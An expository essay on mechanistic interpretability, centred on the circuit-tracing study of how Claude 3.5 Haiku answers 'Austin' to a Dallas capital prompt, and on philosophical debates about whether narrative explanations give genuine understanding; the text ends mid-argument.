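# Whether explanatory narratives give understanding of neural networks, and how interpretability should state its claims

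## Interpretability and explanation: the background and one example

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. It is called "mechanistic" when researchers look for causes inside the network rather than patterns in its behaviour. Most recent work is on large language models, which predict how a piece of text continues. The raw results are measurements. For example, an internal quantity rose when a certain word appeared, and the answer changed when someone set that quantity to zero. Researchers usually go on to give an account in ordinary language, in which the network recognised one thing, worked out another and so arrived at its answer. People disagree about how much such an account teaches its readers, partly over the experiments and partly over what an explanation is.

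### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each input token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does some arithmetic on the lists and adds the result to them. The numbers present at any point in a run are the network's *activations*, and they differ from one input to the next. The *weights* are the numbers that determine what arithmetic the network does, and they are the same for every input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly making small adjustments to them until the network predicts text well. After the last layer, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token and converts these scores into probabilities.

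Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so what the network has computed at the word "Dallas" can reach the end of the sentence. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

Someone who has a neural network's weights can read every number, run the network on any input, stop it midway, change a value and let it continue. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. But the access doesn't by itself explain why the network gives a particular output. Suppose a model completes a sentence about a state capital with "Austin", and someone asks why. The full answer in terms of weights is a correct list of billions of multiplications and additions. No entry is labeled "Texas", and the list doesn't show which calculations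 mattered. Nor does it let anyone predict what the network would do with another city without running the whole network again.

Neurons are hard to interpret because most of them don't respond to just one recognisable thing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes neurons as typically polysemantic, meaning that each one takes part in many seemingly unrelated functions. A suspected reason is superposition. If a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, it can't have a separate neuron for each concept, so it spreads concepts over many neurons.

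### What the tools do

Researchers therefore look for better units than neurons. A *feature* is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers treat as representing something, such as the state of Texas or the end of a clause.

To build a *probe*, a researcher starts from a concept, collects activations from texts that involve it and texts that don't, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. A 2025 report by Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode lists honesty, coordinates in space and time, and the state of a game among the things people have found this way. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it.

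Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* without choosing a concept in advance. It is a second network that they train to reconstruct the first network's activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. They then name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. A related network, the *transcoder*, predicts an MLP's output from its input, also using a few active features. A transcoder can therefore replace a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes the state between steps.

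Researchers test whether the network uses a feature by intervening on it. *Ablation* removes a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero. *Patching* replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different sentence. *Steering* turns a feature up or down by a chosen factor. Researchers call a set of connected parts a *circuit* when they claim it carries out a task, and their evidence normally includes such interventions.

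### Explanation as an answer to what-if questions

Interventions matter so much here because of a view about what explanation is. In the best-known version, from the philosopher James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), X explains Y if changing X would change Y in a predictable way. This is called the *interventionist* account. For example, a barometer's needle falls before a storm reliably enough to forecast by, but it doesn't explain the storm, because pushing the needle down with a finger wouldn't bring rain. Air pressure does help to explain the storm, because changing it would change both the needle and the weather.

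In Woodward's account, an intervention that changes X must set X by itself, overriding whatever normally sets it. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with some other cause of Y. Lowering the pressure of the whole region would move the barometer's needle, but it wouldn't test whether needles cause storms, because the pressure affects storms directly. The relation between X and Y needn't hold everywhere. A spring stretches in proportion to its load until the load is too great, and the rule still explains the stretching below that point. The rule answers *what-if questions*, which ask how the outcome would differ if some cause had been different, and an account that answers more of these questions explains more.

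A probe that detects "Texas" in the activations may have found something that correlates with the model's output without causing it. Ablation and patching test this by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. Networks suit the interventionist account unusually well because experimenters can carry out changes that remain hypothetical in history or astronomy.

In principle, the weights determine the answer to every what-if question about individual numbers in the network, but a question about "Texas" makes no sense until someone has decided which activations count as Texas. A person can also have a correct explanation without grasping it, which is why many philosophers treat understanding as something more than having an explanation.

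### From a prompt to a diagram

In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method, and in the second paper Lindsey and colleagues apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. The second paper's introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The network might do the same, or it might have learned a direct association from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin", with no Texas in between. Both would produce the same output, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the network uses.

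The team did not analyse Haiku directly. They trained a substitute for its MLPs, a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the activations that the transcoder reads at layer $\ell$. The feature activations there are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's estimate of that layer's MLP output adds up what all the features so far write to it:

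$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

Training jointly minimises the squared difference between this estimate and the true output, and a penalty that grows with the number and strength of active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

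Replacing a model's MLPs with the transcoder produces a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well one imitates its original on a smaller, 18-layer research model. The two agreed on the most likely next token for half of a test set that excluded tokens the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. That agreement is respectable, but far too low for studying one particular answer. So for each prompt they build a *local* replacement model, which adds the reconstruction errors back in as constants and holds the attention patterns at their original values. Goodfire, an interpretability company that reproduced the technique, likewise distinguishes the full version, which substitutes all the MLP outputs, from the local version, which preserves them by correcting for the error.

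The local replacement model gives, by construction, exactly the same output as the original model on the one prompt it is built for, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

Even at this stage, the researchers had to decide how many features could be active at once. They aimed for a number in the low hundreds because early trials at that level had given interpretable results in their viewing software. Their judgement of what was interpretable therefore helped determine the units they later used to describe the network.

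Next comes the *attribution graph*, a diagram of the influences at work on this one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the error terms. An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activity of the source times the strength of the connection. With attention frozen, influences between features are linear, so the edges that enter a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. No judgement goes into computing any of this. The trouble is that nobody could read the result, because even a short prompt can yield millions of edges.

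*Pruning* cuts the graph down. The algorithm takes the matrix of edge weights, makes them all positive and rescales them so that each node's inputs sum to one. Call that matrix $M$. The influence of every node on every other, along routes of any length, is then

$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I,$$

where $M^2$ covers routes of two edges, $M^3$ routes of three, and so on. The algorithm keeps the nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for roughly 98% of what is left. Typically a tenth of the nodes survive and one edge in five hundred.

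Ameisen and colleagues call these thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, to preserve the important paths in a graph of manageable size. Changing the thresholds noticeably changes the graph. For one acronym prompt, lowering the node threshold from 0.95 to the default of 0.8 reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55. It also reduced the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features rather than errors, from 0.87 to 0.70. For the published case studies, Lindsey and colleagues tagged nodes of interest to keep them in the graph, then pruned again.

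### Naming, grouping, and the sentence

The remaining features have numbers but no names. To label one, a researcher reads the snippets of text on which it is most active and looks at which output tokens it promotes. Lindsey and colleagues describe the labels as very rough. For example, one of the features they label "Texas" is active on text about law and government in Texas. The label leaves out the legal part, which has no particular relevance to the Dallas prompt.

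Addition gives some idea of how often careful researchers mislabel features, because they can plot a feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly what it does. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text snippets. For example, they had labeled a feature as detecting sums that end in 5, when it actually detects a 6 and a 9 in the last digits of the two numbers. Such errors would be harder to catch in features related to Texas, because nobody can check every relevant text in the same way.

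The researcher then gathers features with related roles into a *supernode* and treats the group as one unit. This step relies more on the researcher's judgment than any other. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by the contexts in which they were active, by their effect on the output or by their connections, "depending on the facet which is important for the claim we are making". They tried clustering algorithms but found none that produced all the groupings they needed for their claims. They admit that the process is somewhat subjective.

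This seems slightly circular, because the claim guides the grouping and the grouped diagram then illustrates the claim. Intervening on the grouping can still test it, since a bad grouping should fail. But without such a test, the diagram is rather weak evidence.

For Dallas, the finished diagram has an arrow from a "Dallas" group to a "Texas" group, and arrows from "Texas" and "capital" that lead to the output through "say a capital" and "say Austin". Based on this, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the model "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally, which coexists alongside 'shortcut' reasoning". They mention the shortcut because the graph also contains positive edges directly from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, but they chose to centre their account on the longer path.

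Some of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin could come from the tool, because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out, cross-layer transcoders shorten paths. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features of the first layer. This is usually convenient, but it means that a direct edge in the graph need not correspond to a single step in the network.

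### Testing the sentence by swapping states

Everything so far concerns the replacement model. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before intervening on Haiku itself. They first inhibited one group at a time. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, activity in "Texas" and "say Austin" fell, "say a capital" stayed about the same, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", activity in "say a capital" fell and "Texas" did not change. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with something other than a capital.

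In the better-known test, the team swapped one state's features for another's. They first ran the same analysis on a prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with "California" in place of "Texas". Then, on the Dallas prompt, they inhibited the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

This is what Woodward says an explanation should deliver. X is the state the features represent, Y is the capital the model names, and changing X changed Y as the account predicts. If Haiku had only memorised a link from "Dallas" to "Austin", changing its Texas features should not have produced the capital of California. Swaps with places other than US states also worked, though some needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit.

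Some of the other results are less impressive than they look, for a reason Ameisen and colleagues explain in the methods paper. The interventions compute the altered MLP outputs once, over a range of layers, and clamp them there. Within that range, the direct effect of one feature on the next follows almost automatically from how the graph defines its edges. If A excites B in the graph, suppressing A will lower B nearly "for free", as they put it. The later effects, on the features that B influences and on the final output, are the informative ones. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the "Sacramento" result, and rather little from the drop in "Texas" after the team suppressed "Dallas".

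The team also chose how strongly to intervene. Setting a feature to zero often changes the output too little, so they would clamp it to a negative multiple of its original value, or add a new feature at well above its usual strength. They call the choice of these factors somewhat ad hoc, and they typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. These interventions may produce activations that no ordinary text would. The swap therefore shows that Haiku *can* get from a represented state to its capital, and that this route can dominate the answer. It doesn't measure how much of the probability of "Austin" came from that route rather than the shortcut in the run without intervention.

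### What the authors concede

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example is selective. They say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, that the published cases come from these successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The figure of a quarter is their rough impression from prompts they chose, and other people might be satisfied more or less easily. Near the end, they write that the mechanism nearly always goes beyond "the narratives we use to describe it".

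Some failures have known causes. The method freezes the attention patterns, so the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens following "(b)", but didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. On an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

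Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the substitute works like the original. On 20 prompts, they found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another according to the graph and the actual effect of ablating the first. They also disturbed the local replacement model and the underlying model in the same way. One layer later, the two changes pointed in fairly similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. They suggest that the circuit descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level. "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" is a very coarse description, which makes it more likely to be accurate.

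### Replications and criticism

Other groups have since found the Texas step in other models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B, Google's small open model, first activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features on a reworded version of the prompt, again with shortcut paths from Dallas to Austin. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes manual work that found very similar two-step circuitry in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. That work traced the model's raw neurons without a transcoder, so the intermediate state can't be just a product of training a transcoder.

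In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues also object that all earlier circuit tracing depended on ad hoc human interpretation of what each feature does, and they offer an automatic procedure instead. One of their tests bears on the names in the Dallas diagram. They gave a language model the description of a group, had it predict which input words would drive the group and which outputs the group would promote, and correlated the predictions with the measured values. The human description of the "Texas" group scored 0.93 for inputs and 0.95 for outputs. Over eight groups, human and automatic descriptions scored about the same on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), but on outputs the human descriptions scored 0.65 and the automatic ones 0.81. The labels people write are therefore informative, but more so about what activates a group than about what the group does.

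Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model, GPT-5 mini, for the grouping step, which can take a researcher one to two hours per graph. The model wrote descriptions of the features in Gemma-2-2B and sorted them into groups. On 100 questions of the Dallas type, half with a US state as the intermediate place and half with a country, it produced a group for that place in 97. In two of the other three, the procedure overlooked suitable features, and in the third, the pruned graph contained none. Setting the group to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer and doubling it raised that probability, even on prompts that Gemma had got wrong. These interventions are milder than the negative multiples in the Haiku study, and their results support the same conclusion.

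GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the model's top predictions, so it could have guessed that there should be a group named "Texas". But it couldn't invent the features, and the effect of suppressing them doesn't depend on what they are called. The procedure did worse on arithmetic, where Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse to capture structure that earlier work had established.

Together, these results are good evidence that several language models represent the state as an intermediate step in producing its capital. Few claims from this method have been checked as much, but the claim covers only particular inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin", but it can't directly show how models store facts. Even within the trace, the arrow from "Texas"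 and "capital" to "say Austin" marks where the network retrieves a fact without explaining how.

Someone who has read only the sentence, and none of the graphs behind it, can answer some what-if questions they couldn't answer before. If California is put in place of Texas, the model should name Sacramento. If the model mistakes which state a city is in, it should tend to name the capital of the wrong state. But this reader can't say when the shortcut would outweigh the two-step path, whether the model would use the same two steps for an obscure town, or what it does with most other prompts. They may well feel that they have seen how the model works. What do they now understand about it?

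## Narrative: what a story adds to a list of causes

A reader could learn the Dallas results as a list of findings, such as that suppressing the "Dallas" features lowers activity in the "Texas" features and that swapping in California changes the answer to "Sacramento". The sentence "The model goes from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas to Austin" draws on the same results, but it has a beginning, a middle and an end, and most people will find it easier to take in and remember.

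Philosophers of history have long debated what a story's shape contributes to an explanation. In *Narrative Explanation*, Velleman (2003) argues that besides conveying information, stories give people a kind of understanding that has little to do with causes. He rejects the most deflationary view, that a story explains only through information that would explain just as well in another form. If that view were right, it wouldn't matter much whether interpretability researchers told stories or printed lists.

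### From annals to narrative

Noël Carroll (2001), in *On the Narrative Connection*, distinguishes three ways of recounting events. *Annals* list events in the order they happened. A *chronicle* does the same for events that concern a single subject. A *narrative* needs some further connection between the events. Someone who says that they woke up, later got dressed and then went to class has given a chronicle of their morning rather than a narrative.

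For Carroll, the missing connection is causal. The earlier events needn't be sufficient for the later ones, but they must be causes without which the later ones wouldn't have happened in the circumstances. In the novelist E. M. Forster's well-known example, "The king died and then the queen died" only gives a sequence, but if the queen died of grief, the king's death helps explain hers. Carroll's own example is Aristarchus, who proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun many centuries before Copernicus did. If Aristarchus had no influence on Copernicus, Carroll sees only a coincidence, even though knowing about Copernicus makes Aristarchus look more significant.

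By this standard, the Dallas story is a narrative because the Texas features affect the answer. It explains only by citing causes, so a list of the same causes should explain just as well.

Louis Mink, a philosopher of history, thought that this missed what narratives are for. As Velleman presents Mink's view, a narrative lets people grasp in one act of thought events that they can only experience one after another. An outcome holds the events together. In *Treasure Island*, every major event helps, hinders or otherwise bears on the search for Flint's treasure. A reader can follow this without learning why the events that helped outweighed those that hindered, so a story can be easy to comprehend in Mink's sense and still explain rather little.

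The Dallas diagram has this kind of unity partly because pruning left little in it that doesn't bear on "Austin". The diagram would be just as easy to grasp as a whole if the substitute model had misrepresented Haiku and some of the arrows were wrong.

Velleman's own view starts from a case in Aristotle's *Poetics*. A man who had murdered Mitys was at a public spectacle when a statue of Mitys fell on him and killed him. Even if the statue fell by accident, so that the two deaths are as unconnected as the two astronomers, they make a good story. According to Velleman, this is because the murder arouses indignation and the second death satisfies it, while Aristarchus arouses no feeling that Copernicus could settle. Similarly, if Forster's queen had laughed at the king's death instead of grieving, and later died after slipping on a banana peel, the audience would still hear a story.

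Velleman explains this by how emotions unfold over time. Fear and puzzlement can arise suddenly, and they prompt people to act in ways that resolve these emotions. Grief and gratification develop out of earlier attitudes, such as love or hope, and are more stable. A story leads its audience from the first kind of emotion to the second, so that by the end they have a settled attitude towards the whole series of events and know what it means to them, whether or not they know what caused it.

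Velleman claims that causation isn't what distinguishes a story from other accounts, not that stories can do without causes. A mutiny or a marriage is already a bundle of causally related events, and without such bundles there would be nothing to tell. Philosophers haven't settled what does distinguish a story. In a draft paper, *Causal properties of narrative explanations tell us what they are*, Farrell (2024) argues that existing accounts neglect or misidentify the distinguishing features of narrative explanations, and looks for them in causal properties after all. But someone could side with Carroll about the definition and still accept that the statue of Mitys satisfies an audience without explaining anything, which is all that Velleman's warning requires.

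### Velleman's warning

The warning rests on three premises:

1. By the end of a story, the audience's feelings about the events have come to rest.
2. The audience takes this for knowing how the events came about. In Velleman's words, it "mistakes emotional closure for intellectual closure".
3. People give more credence to an account that better explains how things happened. This is rational when the account really does explain, but here the audience counts a false sense of explanation as a reason to believe the story.

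Velleman concludes that telling a story is often a way of being believed for no good reason, and he advises legal philosophers to think twice before celebrating storytelling in court.

Velleman himself discusses an apparent counterexample to the first premise. Herodotus tells of Psammenitus, a captured Egyptian king, who stood unmoved while his daughter walked past as a servant and his son went to be executed, then broke down when he saw an old servant among the prisoners. Herodotus doesn't explain why, and readers have disagreed for centuries about what to feel. Velleman replies that Herodotus leaves his audience to complete the story, and that we call such cases stories only by extension. The reply is a little convenient, since it protects the definition by excluding the counterexample. But the warning requires only that many stories leave people with settled feelings, which is hard to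 dispute, so it doesn't depend on the definition.

The second premise is the least well supported. Velleman appeals to what readers will find if they examine their own reactions, but his comparison between stories and jokes weakens his case. A joke also brings its audience to a resolution, in laughter, but people don't then think they know how its events came about. So a feeling of resolution can't be enough to produce the mistake. Presumably the account must also look like an answer to the question "why?". Histories and accounts of what happens inside a neural network both do, so the premise is more plausible for them than for stories in general. Psychological experiments are needed to test whether people really confuse the two kinds of closure.

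To support the third premise, Velleman suggests that readers probably find the death of Mitys's murderer more believable than such a bizarre accident deserves. He admits that this could be wishful thinking, because people like to see murderers punished. He therefore turns to Oedipus, whose downfall requires a chain of coincidences but still makes sense to people who don't believe in fate. But a theatre audience can accept the plot of a tragedy without believing that it happened. Neither case shows anyone accepting a factual report because of how it made them feel.

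The warning describes a risk, and Velleman says that audiences can avoid the error. It doesn't imply that any particular story is false. The "Sacramento" result should persuade someone who has never heard the Dallas story, so belief in the story doesn't depend entirely on its appeal. The risk is greater when nobody has tested a graph by intervening, because readers then have little to judge it by except how well the labels fit together.

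### What else a narrative might do

*Narrative Understanding* (Prescott-Couch 2024) defends narrative in the social sciences without claiming that it conveys a special kind of information. A writer could state a story's causal claim or moral lesson directly and argue for it, usually more clearly than the story does. Elaborate stories aren't especially good at conveying what an experience is like either, because the reader often knows things the characters don't.

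His defence is about how people mentally organise the information. An ordinary phone book and a reverse phone book contain the same pairs of names and numbers, but only the second lets you quickly find a name from a number. Similarly, a narrative and a causal model might contain the same causes but make different inferences easy. His example is Matthew Desmond's *Evicted*, which follows particular landlords and tenants. A reader who has imagined how an eviction disrupts a child's home and schooling may be quicker to judge how a change in eviction policy would affect children's education.

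This is a good reply to the deflationary view, since the form matters even when the information is the same. It partly applies to the Dallas story, which makes it easy to predict what will happen if someone swaps Texas for another state. But readers of *Evicted* predict by imagining people, and they have a lifetime's experience of people. A reader who imagines Haiku as a person recalling geography will predict well only where Haiku resembles a person. They would probably not expect a second, direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" to contribute to the same answer at the same time.

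Prescott-Couch also thinks that people can learn from stories to respond with fitting feelings and motives, and that such responses are part of understanding, at least in human affairs. Someone who feels nothing on learning that a friend is homeless hasn't fully understood the news. He allows that most explanations of the natural world call for no particular feeling, and a computation about state capitals presumably doesn't either. He adds that a story about social life may make readers better people even if it gives them only the illusion of understanding, but stories about transformers don't have this benefit.

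Natural scientists use narrative too. *Narrative science and narrative knowing* (Morgan and Wise, 2017) introduces a collection of studies of how they do so. Scientists construct narratives to fit together different kinds of evidence, which can also show where evidence is missing. They also use narratives to follow a process through its turning points and ask what would have happened if it had gone differently. They can combine narrative with mathematics. A scientist may run a simulation many times, adjust its parameters and gradually build up an account of the process, as in Wise's work on snowflakes. Interpretability researchers do something quite similar when they draw a graph, form a story from it and intervene to test the story.

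These observations show that narrative helps scientists do research, but not that the resulting accounts are correct. Morgan and Wise say that what counts as explanation in a science depends less on a universal ideal than on what satisfies the norms, values and shared knowledge of its community. That may be a fair description, but a community can be too easily satisfied. Lindsey and colleagues call interpretability a pre-paradigmatic field still looking for the right abstractions, so satisfying its norms is a weak guarantee that an account is correct.

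### Judging a story against its rivals

Roth (2017), in *Essentially narrative explanations*, addresses two standard complaints about narratives. The first is that they have no logical form, meaning that no recognised rule of inference leads from the explaining events to the event they explain. The second is that there is therefore no way to judge whether a narrative explains well.

Roth replies that some narratives don't need their narrative form. The philosopher Carl Hempel discussed a car radiator that burst. The same explanation can be given as a story about a driver who forgot the antifreeze or as a deduction from general laws and the conditions at the time. Other explanations can't be converted this way. They concern what Arthur Danto called *narrative sentences*, which describe an earlier event by referring to a later one. An example is "The 40th President of the United States starred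 in *Bedtime for Bonzo*", which is true of 1951, though nobody could have known it then. Roth argues that only a narrative can explain such facts, and that we should judge it much as we judge theories, by comparing it with its rivals case by case.

One of his examples is an experiment with twelve initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in identical environments. After 31,500 generations, one population had evolved a rare ability to metabolise citrate. The researchers had kept samples from every 500 generations, so they could restart evolution from earlier points. The ability arose repeatedly in that lineage, but not in the others. No one could have predicted this from the common starting point, so an explanation has to recount the changes along the way.

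The Dallas case is more like the radiator. The same weights and prompt give the same activations, so nothing else could have happened at any step, and one can state each dependence without telling a story. An account of how training gave Haiku its Texas features might be closer to the bacteria.

Roth's advice to compare rivals helps in either case. Prescott-Couch reports a complaint that narratives rarely state their explanatory hypotheses and seldom mention alternatives. Lindsey and colleagues did both. They compared the two-step account with a memorised shortcut and ran a swap for which the two should give different results. Roth's later book, *The Philosophical Structure of Historical Explanation* (2020), suggests that evaluating many histories depends less on questions of fact than on framing. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over historians because they can often settle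 the facts by experiment. But when Haiku uses both routes, choosing which to put at the centre of the story is still a matter of framing.

### The words of the Dallas story

We can see what the story form adds in the words people use. Lindsey and colleagues describe the first step as "inferring" that Dallas is in Texas, and they write that the "decision" to say Austin "hinges on" a chain of intermediate steps. They made the second statement about the replacement model, before they tested Haiku itself. In DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model "determined internally" that Dallas is in Texas "and then predicted Austin". We could just as naturally say that Haiku works out the state in order to find the capital.

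"Hinges on" states a dependence, and the swap supports it for Haiku, provided that one doesn't read it as excluding the shortcut.

"Inferring", "determined" and "works out" imply more than the interventions show, which is that activity related to Texas occurs between the prompt and the answer and that the answer depends on it. Inferring something normally means accepting it because something else supports it, and the experiments don't distinguish inference from a simple association between a city and its state. "Decision" suggests that the model weighed options and chose one, but several routes contribute to the score for "Austin", which is the highest.

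"Then" describes the order of events accurately, because the layers run in a fixed order and one feature can influence another only from an earlier point in the computation. Morgan and Wise call this kind of order *logical time*, in which relations in a model fix the sequence, rather than clock time. But "then" also suggests causation. Jajdelska, in *Narrative Performance and the ‘Taboo on Causal Inference’*, observes that storytelling helps hearers infer that one episode caused another, whereas people expect scientific writing to state causes explicitly. In the Dallas story, someone tested that inference and it was right. Even so, a series of "then"s misleadingly suggests a single line of events, with no place for the shortcut that runs alongside.

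The phrase "in order to" adds the most to the list of causes, and there is a little evidence against it. When the team suppressed the "capital" features, activity in the "Texas" features stayed about the same. If Haiku identified the state in order to name its capital, one might expect that activity to fall once the request for a capital was gone. It looks more as though "Dallas" activates the Texas features anyway and later steps use them. This is only a hint, since the suppression may not have been able to affect the Texas features at all. "In order to" could also mean that training preserved the Texas features because they improved predictions, much as biologists say that hearts beat in order to move blood. That would be a claim about training, which these experiments didn't examine.

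Purposive language has better support elsewhere in the same study. When Haiku completed a rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of that line. Changing these features there changed the probability of the final word, and changing them at other positions had no effect. Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. The word "planning" still suggests more than they tested, such as an intention to rhyme, but it does correspond to something they could manipulate: a candidate ending that Haiku represents in advance and that affects the line it writes.

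### Puzzlement and discovery

The Dallas case also has something like the emotional shape Velleman describes. He counts puzzlement among the feelings that begin a story, and says it leads people to seek the feelings that come with discovery. In his example, the horror story, discovery brings horror, then fear and finally relief. Interpretability papers evoke milder feelings, but Lindsey and colleagues do start by asking whether Haiku takes two steps or a shortcut. The diagram suggests an answer, and "Sacramento" makes a satisfying end.

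A rival account of closure seems to fit this better. *More on narrative closure* (Klauk, Köppe and Onea, 2016) reconstructs a later proposal of Carroll's, in which readers feel a sense of finality because they judge that the story has answered the main questions its plot raised. Such a judgement can be correct. The swap did answer part of a real puzzle about Haiku, so a reader who feels satisfied isn't simply making Velleman's mistake.

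It is still easy to make a related mistake when a story ends puzzlement instead of indignation. Indignation at a murder isn't a question about causes, so a reader can notice on reflection that the falling statue explained nothing. Puzzlement is about how something came about, so the feeling that ends it is hard to tell apart from having found out. The feeling of finality also covers only the questions the storyteller raised. The swap didn't show how much each route contributed to "Austin", and a reader may not notice this gap because the story ends there.

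The choice of examples makes this more likely. Lindsey and colleagues published cases where they found the graph satisfying, and such cases tend to have good endings whether or not they are typical of the model. A reader can guard against this by asking a what-if question that isn't in the story, such as how likely "Austin" would be if someone removed the shortcut and left the Texas route alone. If they have no idea, they understand less of the mechanism than they felt they did when they reached the ending.

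## Understanding: seeing how causes lead to a result, and being able to use what one sees

When we ask a reader of the Dallas story what removing the shortcut would do, we assume that answers to new questions can show understanding. Many philosophers agree that they can, but disagree about whether the ability to answer is the understanding itself or only a sign of something in the person's mind.

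### Understanding as an ability

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, hold that to understand something is to be able to make correct what-if inferences about it, including inferences about how to bring about a change one wants. Wrong inferences don't count, however confident the person is. Understanding increases with the number and precision of the correct inferences a person can make, although some inferences matter more than others in theory or in practice.

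What-if questions involve a contrast, because explaining a result means showing why it happened rather than something else. "Why did Haiku answer 'Austin'?" is incomplete because it leaves out the alternative. To explain why Haiku answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", we would look at the Texas features. The "say a capital" features matter more for explaining why it named a capital at all, since Haiku continued with something else when the team suppressed them. A person can understand one of these contrasts without understanding the other.

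Kuorikoski and Ylikoski deny that understanding is a special state of mind. A teacher finds out whether a student understands by asking questions. The student may need a good mental model to answer well, but the teacher judges the model by the answers. This lets them separate understanding from the sense of understanding, which is a person's confidence in an ability they may not have.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also allow people to use tools in understanding. Their main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of agents live on a checkerboard with some empty squares, and an agent who is unhappy with its neighbours moves to a random empty square. Even if agents are unhappy only when their own kind makes up less than a third of the neighbourhood, a few moves can make other agents unhappy, who then move too, and the board ends up highly segregated although no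 agent wanted that. Hardly anyone could work this out unaided, let alone how the result depends on the size of a neighbourhood, but people can do so with a computer. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski say that in such a case the modeller and the model understand together.

This causes trouble with neural networks, because anyone with the weights can find the effect of any change by running the network. If understanding can belong to the person and the network together, the network's owner understands it perfectly as soon as training ends.

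Kuorikoski and Ylikoski can begin to reply, because they distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand something else. To understand a model, one must be able to adapt it to new situations and judge which of its parts matter most, as well as solve it. In interpretability, the network is the thing to be understood, so running it is better seen as an experiment than as an inference. But the account then needs a rule about which tools a person may use when answering questions.

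### One letter, four versions

Siegel (2024), in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, accepts the interventionist view of explanation but denies that an explanation is enough for understanding. His argument uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis writes a letter of recommendation for X, who gets a job because of it, meets a partner there and eventually has grandchildren. Without the letter, none of this would have happened. Siegel gives four statements of this history, which we can call the bare, family, hiring and vague versions:

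- *Bare:* Lewis's letter caused X's grandchildren to exist.
- *Family:* The letter got X a job at Cornell. X met a partner while teaching there. They had children, and their children had children.
- *Hiring:* The letter caused X's grandchildren to exist. Lewis wrote it because X's dissertation impressed him, and he posted it to Cornell. Someone who greatly admired Lewis's work was on the committee that hired X.
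- *Vague:* The letter got X a teaching job. X met Y in 1991. A and B were born. X's grandchildren were born.

All four versions are true, and the reader learns from each that something depended on the letter. Only the family version shows how a letter could lead to grandchildren. Siegel concludes that all four explain, but only that one gives understanding.

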